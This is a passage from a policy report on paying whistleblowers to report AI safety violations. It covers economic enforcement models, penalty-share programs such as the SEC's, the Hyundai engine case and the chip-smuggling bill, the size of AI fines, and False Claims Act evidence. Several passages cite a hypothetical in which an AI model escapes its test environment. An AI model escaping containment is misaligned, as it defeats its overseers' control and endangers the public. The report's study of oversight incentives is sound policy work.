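In *Of Snitches and Riches*, Givati (2017) uses relationships like these to reach the surprising conclusion that minor violations may need larger rewards than serious ones. The law usually punishes minor violations less, so the company must face a higher chance of detection to be deterred. He also concludes that young employees of a start-up may need larger rewards than car workers close to retirement, because they have more of a career to lose. He notes that the regulations on how the SEC and the tax authorities set awards don't include the offender's gain, the informant's personal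 losses from reporting or the chance that a report succeeds.

The least intuitive result, in the last row of the table, is that the reward should rise when false reports are more likely to succeed. A higher reward attracts more true reports than false ones, as long as true ones are likelier to succeed, so it restores some of the company's incentive to obey. But in the starting case, no reward deters the company once false reports succeed more than about 57 percent of the time.

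A reward may stop being worthwhile long before that. If the company obeys the law, every report is false. If 10 percent of false reports succeed, only employees who would lose less than $254,000 by reporting would file one, and the expected personal cost of these reports is about $8,000. If 50 percent succeed, about half of all employees would file one, and the expected cost is about $526,000. An inspection program that deterred the company for $100,000 would therefore cost less than the false reports only at the 50 percent success rate. Givati finds that, in general, informants are better than police when the risk of a false report is small enough, because police always use up real resources.

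The same reasoning explains why the best reward first rises with personal cost and then drops to zero. If the violation does $2 million of expected damage, as in the escape example, and the company gains $400,000 from it, preventing it is worth $1.6 million. The required reward and the burden on people who file false reports both grow in step with personal costs. If false reports succeed half the time, the burden reaches $1.6 million when the highest personal cost is about $12.2 million and the reward is $12.5 million. Beyond that point, society is better off offering no reward and tolerating the violation. If false reports succeeded only 10 percent of the time, a reward would remain worthwhile until the highest personal cost was near $800 million. High salaries alone are therefore a weak argument against rewarding AI employees for reporting, unless false reports about AI are easy to pass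 off as true.

De Mot and Mungan (2024), in *Whistle-blowing and the incentive to hire*, observe that harm in Givati's model determines whether to offer a reward but not how large it should be. A violation that does ten times the damage calls for the same payment if the fine and the company's gain are the same. This result depends on the regulator knowing what the company gains. When De Mot and Mungan assume the regulator doesn't know, a larger reward deters some additional companies. Deterring them is worth more when each violation does more damage, so the best reward rises with harm. Polinsky's bounty rises with harm for a similar reason, since the people in his model differ in how much they gain. A regulator is unlikely to know what an AI developer gained by skipping a test, so the models with hidden gains seem more realistic.

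The amounts in the table are much smaller than the $12.2 million needed to persuade an employee with $2 million at stake and a one-in-five chance of payment. This is partly because the table assumes better odds of payment, and partly because deterrence doesn't require the typical employee to report. With a $4 million fine and a $635,000 reward, only about 13 percent of employees would report a real violation, but that is enough to make a calculating company obey the rule. If the company breaks the rule by mistake, the other 87 percent or so would say nothing.

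Other models include drawbacks of large rewards that Givati leaves out. De Mot and Mungan focus mainly on companies that avoid hiring likely whistleblowers. Iwasaki (2018), in *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting*, predicts that employees stop raising problems internally once rewards are high enough.

### Why the fine limits the reward

Polinsky's bounty of 167 exceeds the fine of 100, and the $2.54 million reward exceeds the fine of $1 million, so both break Beri and Baker's rule that the reward must stay below the sanction. In the second case, a company and an employee who staged a violation together would gain $1.54 million, plus the $400,000 the company saved from the violation. The employee would also lose little by reporting, since the people who would normally retaliate are in on the plan. Polinsky adds that a payment above the fine gives enforcers a reason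 to make up offenses, which an informant could do without the company's help.

Landes and Posner noticed that a reward below the fine creates the reverse problem, an incentive for bribery. With a $1 million fine and a $250,000 reward, the company and the employee both do better with a secret payment of $500,000 than with a report. Only a reward equal to the fine removes both temptations, which was the attraction of Becker and Stigler's proposal. Bribery is probably the less serious problem, because the company must pay everyone who knows. If five employees know, their silence costs more than $1.25 million, which exceeds the fine. Any of them could also take the money and report anyway.

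The limit is therefore worth respecting, but it depends on everything the company loses because of the report, not just the fine. If the regulator also delays a model that would have earned $50 million, no company would stage a breach to share a $2.54 million reward, even if the fine is only $1 million. The fine may not deter a manager at all, because the shareholders pay it. A manager who arranges a breach with a friend on the staff could take half of a $250,000 reward without losing any money. Rules about who may collect a reward have to address this case. The SEC's rules do so in part, because the agency can reduce the award of someone who took part in the misconduct, as Iwasaki notes.

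Raising the fine helps more than increasing the reward. In the starting case, the reward is $2.54 million, or 254 percent of the fine. Quadrupling the fine to $4 million cuts the reward to $635,000, or 16 percent of the fine, which is within the range the SEC already pays.

### When motives change the answer

Higher fines have their own drawback if some people report out of spite. In *An Economic Model of Whistle-Blower Policy*, Heyes and Kapur (2009) studied how severe penalties should be, and how readily a regulator should act on tips, when informants receive no reward. They considered three motives for reporting: to clear one's conscience, to make society better off, or to harm the employer.

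Heyes and Kapur find that the best policy depends on why employees report. An employee who reports to ease their conscience may do so whatever the regulator does next. One who wants to prevent damage has little reason to accept the personal consequences if the regulator ignores most tips. For someone with a grudge, a bigger fine is itself a kind of reward. Heyes and Kapur also find that the best policy in general involves neither the maximum penalty nor the routine pursuit of every complaint, even when pursuing complaints is free. Becker, by contrast, advised setting the fine as high as offenders can pay.

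Their model can't be used to calculate the reward, but it does give a reason not to set one by assuming that everybody reports for money. Moral motives and grudges were both common among the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, and a single case may well involve more than one. If AI employees resemble them, raising fines to keep rewards modest would also attract some reports meant mainly to hurt the company. That seems tolerable if the regulator can check the facts, since a spiteful report can still be true.

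### Bounties for private AI regulators

The theory has one direct application to AI safety, though it concerns regulators rather than employees. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which the government requires AI companies to hire private regulators. A careful regulator pays for good testing tools and expert staff, while a careless one saves the money and detects nothing. Companies see which kind they face before deciding how safe to be. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and some are safe only when their regulator is careful.

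Bova and colleagues compared two ways for the government to pay regulators. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only when it catches an unsafe company. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator and takes the money back from those that missed unsafe behavior. In their main example, being careful costs a regulator 1, the payment is 1.2, and a careful regulator catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time. These numbers give the following profits.

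| How companies behave | Bounty, careful regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilant incentive, careful regulator | Vigilant incentive, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most. Under a bounty, the careful regulator loses its whole investment, because companies behave well when it is watching. It catches nobody, so it collects nothing however large the bounty is. If companies were always unsafe, a bounty above about 1.67 would make careful work profitable, but only until companies noticed and became safe. Regulators would then cut back, and unsafe behavior would return. In simulations where regulators and companies copied their more successful rivals, regulators under a bounty learned not to invest, and companies acted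 as they would have with no regulatory market.

This is the same problem of vanishing revenue that Polinsky described, but here competition does not solve it, because each company can respond to the particular regulator it faces. Bova and colleagues also warn that regulators with nobody to catch might exaggerate or invent unsafe behavior. The vigilant incentive avoids the loss of income by paying regulators for deterrence even when there is nobody to catch. In the example, it has to be larger than 1, the extra cost of being careful. If it is much larger, regulators slow down companies when society would prefer the companies to take the risk, although the researchers think generous payment is justified when an AI accident would do a lot of damage to outsiders. The government also needs its own way of finding unsafe companies, or it cannot tell which regulators missed them.

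How much of this applies to informants depends on how they get their information. An engineer at an AI company draws a salary whether or not there is anything to report, and does not stop watching because the company has behaved well for a year, so losing bounty income hardly matters. It matters a good deal to outside researchers who spend months trying to break a model's safeguards, and to any firm set up to investigate AI developers in return for a share of fines. They would earn the least when developers were being careful, and developers could become less careful once they quit. A reward for outsiders may therefore need to cover some of the cost of looking as well as the value of what they find.

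### Where AI doesn't fit the models

Nearly all of these models assume a company that knows it is committing an offense. The informant is useful because the company fears being reported, and ideally no true report is ever made. But an AI model can escape from a test environment at a company that broke no rule and did not know the escape was possible. Fear of being reported cannot deter a mistake that nobody knows they are making. A report is still useful in that case because someone can then fix the environment, but a theory that counts only deterrence gives it no value. The silence of 87 percent of employees in the deterrence example would then be a serious loss. Iwasaki's model is a partial exception because it allows internal reports to prevent a violation before it happens, but it still doesn't cover cases where no rule would be broken.

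Harm is also difficult to measure. In Polinsky's example, when harm increases from 70 to 110, the best bounty rises from 45 to 167, so misestimating the harm by a third can change the payment more than threefold. Estimates of damage from an AI accident can easily be off by much more. Givati's approach uses the company's gain instead, but that may be just as hard to estimate when the gain is a few weeks' lead over a competitor.

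Finally, fines in these models deter only up to the amount the offender can pay. Landes and Posner assume that fines above an offender's resources have no additional effect, and Polinsky caps the fine at the offender's wealth. A small developer could cause damage far greater than its assets. The largest developers can pay large fines, so for them the limit is the statutory maximum. If releasing a model a month early is worth $50 million and the maximum fine is $1 million, breaking the rule is profitable even when detection is certain. A reward could still expose the violation, but it could not deter the company unless the report also led to something that cost the company more than the fine, such as an order to withdraw the model.

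## Should the reward be a share of the penalty?

American law usually sets the reward as a percentage of what the company pays. An informant who gives an agency original information that helps it win or settle a case normally receives 10 to 30 percent of the money after the company has paid. Congress applied this range to securities fraud in 2010 and to car safety in 2015, and in May 2026 the Senate voted to apply it to AI chip smuggling.

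### Why legislatures like a percentage

Rewards paid as a share of the penalty cost taxpayers almost nothing. The SEC pays its awards from a fund financed entirely by sanctions on lawbreakers, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The fund held about $319 million at the end of that fiscal year.

Supporters also argue that these programs bring in more than they cost. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, estimates the penalties involved from the $2.2 billion that the SEC had awarded by then. If awards were between 10 and 30 percent of penalties, informants had contributed to $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. But the SEC would have won some of those cases without help, so the gain from offering rewards is smaller by an unknown amount.

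Basing the reward on the penalty also saves the agency from working out what a report was worth. In the escape example, no official would have to guess the chance of a model reaching a power grid. But the agency still has to choose a share within the band, and the top is three times the bottom.

Finally, the informant gets nothing until a company pays, which makes it hard to profit from an invented report. By then, an agency has investigated the accusation and found enough to make the company pay. The payment doesn't guarantee that the company was guilty, since many companies settle.

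### The SEC's program

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. Sanctions include fines and disgorgement, the illegal profit a wrongdoer has to hand over. In one of the largest cases, insiders revealed that the brokerage Merrill Lynch had been using billions of dollars of customers' money for its own trading. Merrill paid $415 million in 2016, and two years later the SEC awarded three whistleblowers a combined $83 million, or 20 percent.

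The agency raises the percentage for important information, help during the investigation and also reporting the problem inside the company. It lowers it for people who took part in the misconduct, obstructed their company's internal reporting system or waited too long to report. Since December 2020 it has presumed that an informant should get the full 30 percent if that is no more than $5 million and nothing counts against them. Thirty percent reaches $5 million when the agency collects about $16.7 million, so an AI program with the same rule would normally pay the maximum share of a small fine.

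However, a share of the penalty is worth nothing if the regulator never collects any money. In September 2025 the SEC granted an award to a whistleblower who had explained complicated transactions to its staff and identified key witnesses, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing in the case.

The program had awarded more than $2.2 billion by late 2024, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and it awarded about $218 million more over the next two years.

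| Fiscal year | Total awarded | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.25 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The figures for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*. They contradict a claim from the summer that the average award had reached a historic low. Wang (2026), in *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*, counted $88 million for 27 people by early August, an average of more than $3 million, which is well above the previous year's average. But the typical award had shrunk. Three people received $77 million of the total, and the median was below $500,000.

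The median is probably the better guide for an employee deciding whether to report, because a few very large awards pull up the average. Even if it were certain and immediate, a $500,000 award would cover a quarter of the $2 million loss in the worked example.

The odds of getting an award are somewhat better than the fiscal 2024 totals imply. Those totals give odds of one in 530, but two individuals sent in more than 14,000 of that year's tips. Excluding their tips, the ratio is roughly one in 230.

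Future awards also depend on how hard the agency pursues companies. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. Even if tips had led to all of those orders and the agency had collected every dollar, 30 percent would be $329 million, little more than half of what it awarded in 2023. An employee who reports today cannot know how strict the agency will be when the case ends several years from now.

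### The Hyundai engineer

The closest precedent for rewarding reports of physical danger comes from the car industry. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2024), Congress created a whistleblower program at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in 2015. Employees and contractors of carmakers, parts suppliers and dealerships can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collects when the sanctions exceed $1 million.

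The agency made its first award in November 2021, to a former Hyundai engineer named Kim Gwang-ho. According to Axios' *U.S. auto safety regulator awards over $24M to Hyundai whistleblower* (2021), Kim had evidence that Hyundai and its sister company Kia were hiding a design flaw that made engines seize and catch fire. NHTSA's *Whistleblower Award Determination*, which withholds the engineer's name, describes what happened. Kim raised the problem inside the company without success, then went to the agency's office in August 2016. The agency opened two investigations the following May and settled with both carmakers in November 2020. Kim sat for several interviews and kept supplying documents during those years, and the award came more than five years after the first visit.

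It was $24.3 million, about twice the $12.2 million reporting threshold in the worked example. Kim had asked for much more. Hyundai and Kia had agreed to penalties of $210 million, but these had three parts:

| Part of the penalty | Amount | Kim's share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash paid to the government | $81 million | 30 percent, or $24.3 million |
| Money the companies had to spend on safety testing and data systems | $56 million | 30 percent of anything the government later collects |
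| Penalties deferred as long as the companies comply | $73 million | Undecided |

Kim argued that the safety spending should count, which would have raised the award to $41.1 million. NHTSA replied that the law allowed it to share only money the government had collected. The decision cost Kim $16.8 million, unless the companies fail to spend the safety money as promised.

An AI regulator would face the same conflict. It might reasonably prefer that a developer spend $10 million on better test environments rather than pay it to the treasury. Under NHTSA's rule, the employee who revealed the problem would then lose up to $3 million. A legislature could avoid this by basing the award on the full amount a company agrees to pay or spend, but it would then need another source of money for part of the award.

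The size of Kim's award depended little on how dangerous the defect was. NHTSA penalized the carmakers for recalling more than 1.6 million vehicles too late and for giving the agency inaccurate information. The award comes to about $15 per vehicle, and NHTSA could set it without estimating how many fires the report prevented. If Hyundai had listened to Kim and recalled the cars promptly, there would have been no penalty to share.

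One large award is also weak evidence of how well the program works. In March 2026, NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page still listed no other awards. The agency didn't finalize the program's rules until December 2024, nine years after Congress created the program, although the agency could pay awards before then.

### The chip-smuggling bill

A Senate bill would apply the same method to part of the AI industry. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, a small agency in the Commerce Department, enforces the rules. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the Senate passed on May 20, 2026, would let the secretary of commerce pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected. To set the percentage, the secretary would consider whether the information was accurate, relevant, timely and useful. The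 bill's factors do not include the harm done by the smuggling or what the informant lost by reporting.

Informants would have to swear to their information under penalty of perjury. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and would normally update the informant every 90 days. Payment could still be slow, because the investigation itself would only have to finish in a "reasonable" time.

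The U.S. House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, introduced in December 2025, requires the secretary to pay a reward ("shall"), while the Senate version only allows it ("may"). That difference could matter more than a few percentage points to someone about to risk a career, because a discretionary award is less likely to be paid. However, the House version provides a reward only when the fine exceeds $1 million, a condition the Senate dropped. It is unclear how far the bill has advanced in the House since the Senate vote, or whether Congress will add it to the annual defense bill.

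Both versions limit awards for people who learned of a violation through compliance or internal audit work, presumably because these people already have a duty to fix such problems. The limits don't apply to someone who reasonably believes that a report is necessary to prevent significant financial harm or that the company is obstructing an investigation, or to someone who told the company about the violation at least 120 days earlier.

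Copying this rule into an AI safety law would be a mistake. The people most likely to discover a dangerous capability are those whose job is to test for it, and a court might well treat some of them as compliance staff. California's law mainly protects this group from retaliation, so an AI program with the chip bill's rule could exclude the people California protects. The exceptions would not help much. A model that might injure people does not obviously threaten "financial" harm, and the 120-day wait would end long after a test scheduled for next week.

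The chip bill has one large advantage over a similar scheme for AI safety: the fines can be enormous. The bureau can impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, so someone who reported a $100 million shipment could receive up to $60 million, or 30 percent of a $200 million fine. The *Issue Brief* from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, gives a larger example. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, may face a $1 billion fine for chips that ended up with the Chinese company Huawei, and a 30 percent share of that would be $300 million.

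Even here the method fails when the violator cannot pay. Grunewald, who works at the same institute, notes that many smugglers are small resellers in places such as Singapore or Malaysia. They may have no assets in the United States and too little money to pay a fine that matches the size of the shipment. An employee of such a reseller might then get no reward, even for excellent evidence.

### What a share of an AI fine would pay

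If the AI safety laws now on the books gave informants 30 percent of the fine, these would be the largest possible rewards for a single violation:

| Law | Maximum fine | 30 percent share |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $300,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | $900,000 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model, company with €500 million turnover or less | €15 million | €4.5 million |
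| EU AI Act, general-purpose model, company with €10 billion turnover | €300 million | €90 million |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the other two state laws, and its fines would have to be many times larger than theirs to change the conclusion.

The state fines are far too small for a share of them to provide a sufficient reward. To the employee in the worked example, who has a one-in-five chance of payment after four years, a promise of $300,000 is worth about $49,000 today. To reach the $12.2 million threshold, the fine would have to be about $40.5 million with a 30 percent share, or about $122 million with a 10 percent share.

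The SEC, NHTSA and the House chip bill all require sanctions of more than $1 million for a reward. If California copied that condition, a single violation of SB 53 could never qualify, because the maximum fine is $1 million.

The size of the fine that is needed depends heavily on the other conditions:

| The employee's situation | Reporting threshold | Fine needed at 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Loses $2 million, 20 percent chance of payment, four-year wait | $12.2 million | $40.5 million |
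| The law protects the equity, so the loss is only $500,000 | $3.0 million | $10.1 million |
| Loses $2 million, 80 percent chance of payment, one-year wait | $2.6 million | $8.8 million |
| Loses $500,000, 80 percent chance of payment, one-year wait | $656,000 | $2.2 million |

New York's fine for a repeat violation could reach the amount in the last row. But the formula ignores long waits, such as Kim's of more than five years, and most people's dislike of risk. The comparison also assumes that the regulator would impose close to the maximum fine, which regulators don't always do.

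Small fines also undermine the claim that the program pays for itself. After paying the informant $300,000 out of $1 million, a state would have $700,000 left to investigate the case, review the tips that led nowhere and defend its decision in court. The export bureau already collects a median of about $13 million a year in penalties, by Grunewald's count, which could help start a chip program, but a new AI regulator would have no such income.

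### Could lawmakers make the share large enough?

The most direct solution is to raise the fines. The EU allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, so the maximum grows with the company. A developer with annual revenue of $1.35 billion could be fined up to $40.5 million. The leading developers have higher revenue than that, so for them the European maximum would support a reward of the necessary size. It would do much less for an employee of a start-up with a dangerous model and hardly any revenue, because the company might be unable to pay even the €15 million that the EU allows as an alternative.

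Fines that large would also deter more violations, as the enforcement models predict. But a company has more reason to fight a $40 million fine than a $1 million one, and the case may take longer. It may also end in a settlement like Hyundai's, in which the cash was less than 40 percent of the announced penalty. A maximum of $40.5 million wouldn't be enough if developers usually settled for less. To yield $40.5 million in cash at Hyundai's ratio, the announced penalty would have to be about $105 million.

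Raising the informant's share helps less. A share of 50 percent would still require a $24.3 million fine in the starting case. Even all of a $1 million fine would not cover the $2 million loss, and the reward would also have to make up for the risk and the wait. Covering all of this would take a reward larger than the fine, which would bring back the danger of staged violations. Grunewald considers such violations very unlikely under existing programs.

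The reward could also be a share of all penalties that result from the same report. The SEC already counts penalties from some related cases that other authorities bring, and the House chip bill would let the secretary do the same. An employee who revealed that a developer had broken its safety framework might also expose false statements to investors or to a federal agency that bought the model. Securities penalties or False Claims Act damages could then be much larger than the state fine.

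Adding up only the state AI fines would achieve little. The maximum fines for a first violation in California and New York total $2 million, which would mean a reward of $600,000. An American program also could not easily count the much larger European fine, because it would be sharing money that a foreign authority had collected. The House chip bill limits related cases to those brought by U.S. government bodies.

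The state maximums apply to each violation, so a developer that broke California's law 41 times could owe $41 million. A regulator might find several violations in one incident, such as a missing assessment, a false statement and a late report, but finding 41 would require a very strained reading of the law.

Disgorgement looks more promising. More than two-thirds of the money that the SEC won in fiscal 2026 was illegal profit and interest on it, not fines. Suppose a developer skipped a required test and gained $50 million by releasing its model a month early. If the law made the company hand over that gain and pay a $1 million fine, a 30 percent share would be $15.3 million, above the threshold. The amount a company lost would also rise with its gain, which is closer to the recommendation from the enforcement models. But someone would have to prove how much the early release was worth. The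 reward would no longer be a percentage of an easily settled figure, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute the amount.

### When there is no penalty to share

None of these changes would help an employee who reports a danger at a company that broke no rule, because there would be no penalty to share.

Car safety law deals with part of this problem. An engineer can qualify as a whistleblower by reporting a defect that is likely to cause death or serious injury, without working out whether the company broke the law. Carmakers also have a legal duty to report such defects, so hiding one is a violation that can lead to a fine. An AI law could impose a similar duty to disclose dangerous capabilities, as the House bill from June would. An employee who revealed a concealed capability might then be paid.

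The duty would not help the employee in the escape example who warns the company and the government before the test. If the developer then repairs the environment and files its report on time, it has complied with the law and owes no penalty.

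## What have the False Claims Act's rewards achieved?

The False Claims Act provides the longest record of what happens when informants get a share of the money recovered. Congress passed it in 1863 and strengthened it in 1986, mainly because of abuses by defense contractors. Most of the money recovered under the act now comes from health care, as does the best evidence on its effects.

### How a suit works

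A relator hires a lawyer, because the courts do not let relators represent themselves, and files a complaint in a federal district court. The complaint stays under seal, so the accused company does not know about it while the Justice Department investigates. The department then decides whether to join the suit. If it joins, government lawyers help run the case; otherwise, the relator can continue alone. Few cases go to trial. In those that do, the government or the relator must prove that the fraud more likely than not happened, which is much easier than meeting the standard for a criminal conviction.

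A company that loses can owe three times the amount of its false claims, plus a penalty for each claim. The relator gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25 to 30 percent if it does not. Suppose a hospital overbilled the government by $10 million. Triple damages would be $30 million, and the relator's share would be $4.5 million to $7.5 million if the government joined or $7.5 million to $9 million if it did not.

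### How much money is involved

Settlements and judgments exceeded $6.8 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the highest annual total ever, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Relators' suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of that. Relators filed 1,297 new suits during the year, a record, and the government opened 401 investigations.

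The government has not collected all of this money. The total includes large judgments still under appeal, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance*. The largest is a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a drug company owned by Johnson & Johnson. The uncollected money is probably one reason relators received so little that year. *DOJ Reports Record $6.8 Billion in False Claims Act Recoveries* (2026), a summary by the whistleblower law firm Brown, LLC, mentions payments of $330 million, which appears to be the relators' total. Even a 15 percent share of $5.3 billion would have been $795 million.

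Annual totals are a poor guide to what one relator can expect. The best source is *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023), which uses Justice Department records of 5,967 completed suits filed between 1986 and 2012. Only 32 percent of the suits recovered any money. Among those that did, the median relator received about $229,000, but a few enormous awards raised the average to almost $3 million. The median suit took two and a half years.

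These odds are better than those in the worked example, where an AI employee with $2 million to lose had a one-in-five chance of payment after four years. With a 32 percent chance and a wait of two and a half years, the reporting threshold falls from $12.2 million to about $7 million, which is still about 30 times the median award.

### Did the suits reduce Medicare fraud?

A successful suit can be worth much more than the settlement, because it can also stop a fraud that would otherwise have continued. Leder-Luis, an economist at Boston University, tried to measure the savings from stopping fraud in Medicare, the federal health insurance program for people over 65 and people with disabilities.

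He started with 325 Justice Department press releases about Medicare and whistleblowers. He found 170 that he might be able to match to billing records and sorted them into 54 types of fraud. He then studied the four largest types he could trace in the data, each with settlements of more than $100 million. Together, the four types involved hundreds of hospitals and other companies.

To calculate the savings, he estimated what Medicare would have spent if nobody had sued, using a method called synthetic control. For three of the frauds, he used other types of medical spending that had grown similarly before the first suit as comparisons. For unnecessary hospital admissions, he used spending at hospitals in states where relators had not sued any hospital over them. In each case, he combined the comparisons into a weighted average that closely matched the suspicious spending up to the first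 suit. If actual spending then fell below that average, he counted the gap as savings.

The usual version of this method compares spending in the same months. But fraudulent billing often grows unusually fast, so Leder-Luis couldn't always find a good match. He therefore let the comparison series shift in time. For example, a procedure whose costs began rising quickly in 2005 could serve as a comparison for one whose costs did so in 2002. He also subtracted any increase in spending on substitute treatments, counted savings only for the first five years after a suit, and discounted later savings at 10 percent a year.

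| Alleged fraud | Settlements | Estimated savings over five years | Savings per dollar of settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals inflated their claims for unusually expensive patients | $923 million | $17.5 billion | $18.92 |
| A drug company promoted Botox for unapproved uses | $600 million | −$42 million | −$0.07 |
| Hospitals kept spine patients overnight without need | $214 million | $281 million | $1.31 |
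| Hospitals admitted emergency patients without need | $172 million | $1.2 billion | $7.09 |
| All four | $1.9 billion | $18.9 billion | $9.90 |

The spine cases show why estimates of savings should count spending on substitute treatment. Medicare paid hospitals $6,000 to $11,000 for the operation with a short stay but only $500 to $2,000 for the same operation as an outpatient procedure. After the suits, spending on short stays fell by $539 million compared with the synthetic control, while spending on outpatient spine procedures rose by $258 million, for a net saving of $281 million.

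Botox is the one case where the suits saved nothing. Allergan, its manufacturer, settled allegations that it had promoted the drug for headaches and told doctors to disguise the reason for the injections when they billed Medicare. About two months later, the Food and Drug Administration approved Botox for migraines, which made much of the spending legitimate.

Rewards tied to penalties can be larger for suits that save the government less. In the Botox case, Allergan paid $210 million of its settlement for federal civil liability, more than all the hospitals in the emergency-admission cases paid for unnecessary admissions. If whistleblowers had received the same percentage of those sums, those in the Botox case would have earned more, even though their suits saved Medicare nothing and the hospital suits saved it $1.2 billion. Leder-Luis points out that the act rewards whistleblowers only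 for past damage, and suggests that they could also receive a share of the later savings.

### What the program costs

Leder-Luis estimated that federal agencies and courts spent at most $108.5 million on health care suits under the act in 2018. The Justice Department's share, $99.1 million, probably overstates its spending on these suits because it includes other work on health care fraud. He put the legal costs of whistleblowers and companies at roughly another $109 million, based on the cost of malpractice suits, but that may be too low because large fraud cases can be much more complicated.

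Like Givati, he treated the relators' rewards as a transfer, not a cost to society. Taxpayers might see this differently, because if the government would have found the fraud anyway, a 25 percent reward is money the treasury could have kept.

The suits could also harm patients if they made hospitals too afraid to provide treatment. Leder-Luis found no evidence that spine patients were worse off after the suits. In *Reducing Waste through Anti-Fraud Enforcement*, Howard and Leder-Luis (2026) studied the emergency-admission suits with a different method, which used the fact that relators sued different hospitals at different times. Admission rates fell by 3.6 percentage points and death rates did not rise. Medicare saved $1.3 billion over five years, close to the earlier estimate of $1.2 billion.

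Other ways of stopping fraud may be cheaper than paying informants. Shi's *Monitoring for Waste* found that a large Medicare audit program saved $24 to $29 for each dollar spent on monitoring. When some companies billed Medicare for ambulance rides that patients didn't need, a rule requiring approval in advance worked better than lawsuits. Microeconomic Insights' *Ambulance Taxis* estimates that applying the rule nationally from 2003 would have saved about $4.8 billion and cost less than $30 million a year. But Medicare already has the bills its auditors need, while a regulator auditing an AI developer would first need access to the company's models and internal test results.

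### Who stopped the largest fraud?

One case, the inflated hospital claims, accounts for $17.5 billion of the $18.9 billion in savings. The suits may have caused only a small part of those savings.

Medicare pays hospitals a fixed fee for each diagnosis and adds an "outlier payment" when a patient is unusually expensive to treat. The formula for these extra payments estimated a hospital's costs partly from its list prices. Tenet, a large hospital company, discovered that it could collect more of them by raising those prices. The SEC later alleged in a complaint against Tenet that the scheme would probably have stayed secret from investors if an analyst at the investment bank UBS Warburg had not worked it out. The analyst published a report in about October 2002, and Tenet's share price immediately fell by about 14 percent.

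An insurance company had also raised concerns in mid-October, which led to a federal audit, according to California Healthline's *HHS Office of Inspector General Will Audit Medicare Outlier Payments at Tenet*. The first whistleblower suit over the scheme came on November 4. In January, Tenet said it would cut its outlier billing from $65 million a month to $8 million. It did so "in anticipation of new CMS regulations," according to California Healthline's *Tenet To Voluntarily Reduce Medicare Outlier Payments by $700 Million Per Year*. CMS runs Medicare.

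CMS (2003) announced the new regulations in June, saying it would use more recent cost data and stop using the statewide averages that Tenet had exploited. This closed the loophole for every hospital, whether or not a relator had sued it. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the health department's internal watchdog, had warned CMS early about the problem.

Leder-Luis's method counts the whole drop in outlier payments as a result of the suits. Yet the first complaint was under seal, so other hospitals probably didn't know about it when the payments began to fall. Those hospitals had good reason to react to the analyst's report, the audit and the coming rule. The suits recovered $923 million and may have discouraged similar schemes, but Medicare would very likely have ended these payments without the suits.

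The size of the saving is also doubtful. CMS estimated that the abuse cost taxpayers just over $2 billion in 2002. Five years at that rate would be about $10 billion before discounting, so reaching $17.5 billion requires assuming that the payments would have kept growing. When Leder-Luis assumed that spending on all four frauds would have stayed flat, his total fell from $18.9 billion to $5.56 billion. A straight-line projection of past growth gave $13.7 billion, and a version that adjusted for changes affecting all types of spending in the same month gave $27.6 billion. None of these alternatives separates the effect of the suits from the effect of the new rule.

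He also ran placebo tests, in which he pretended that relators had sued over one of the comparison categories and estimated the "savings". The outlier case ranked above all of its placebos. But he names only five comparison categories for that case, so it would rank first by chance about one time in six.

Without the outlier, the other three cases saved $1.46 billion on settlements of $987 million, or about $1.50 per dollar of settlement. This is a more believable estimate of what a large, successful suit achieves. It still can't be applied to the average suit, because Leder-Luis deliberately chose some of the biggest successes. But he also didn't count the savings from frauds that companies never attempted because they feared a whistleblower, which could be large.

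### Do larger rewards bring better cases?

Even if the suits are worthwhile, some relators might have come forward for smaller rewards. Dey and colleagues studied whether stronger incentives produce more suits. They used three federal appeals court rulings that increased the damages or penalties available, or gave relators more power to negotiate a settlement. Each ruling applied only in certain parts of the country, so the researchers could compare courts that had to follow it with courts that did not. Their sample included more than 5,000 suits from 1994 to 2012.

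Courts bound by a ruling received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department's investigations in those courts became 36.5 percent longer, which Dey and colleagues take as a sign that relators were bringing more valuable information. The share of suits the department joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If the larger rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, both shares should have fallen.

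The last two results have another possible explanation. The rulings that made a suit more valuable to a relator could also have made it more valuable to the government and more dangerous for the company. The department would then have had more reason to join, and the company more reason to settle, even if the evidence was no better. The increase in the number of suits is easier to interpret. It suggests that some people respond to money, but the response was modest.

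The study also doesn't show what the percentage should be. The rulings changed several legal terms by different amounts, so we can't calculate how many more suits relators would file if a legislature raised their share from 15 to 30 percent.

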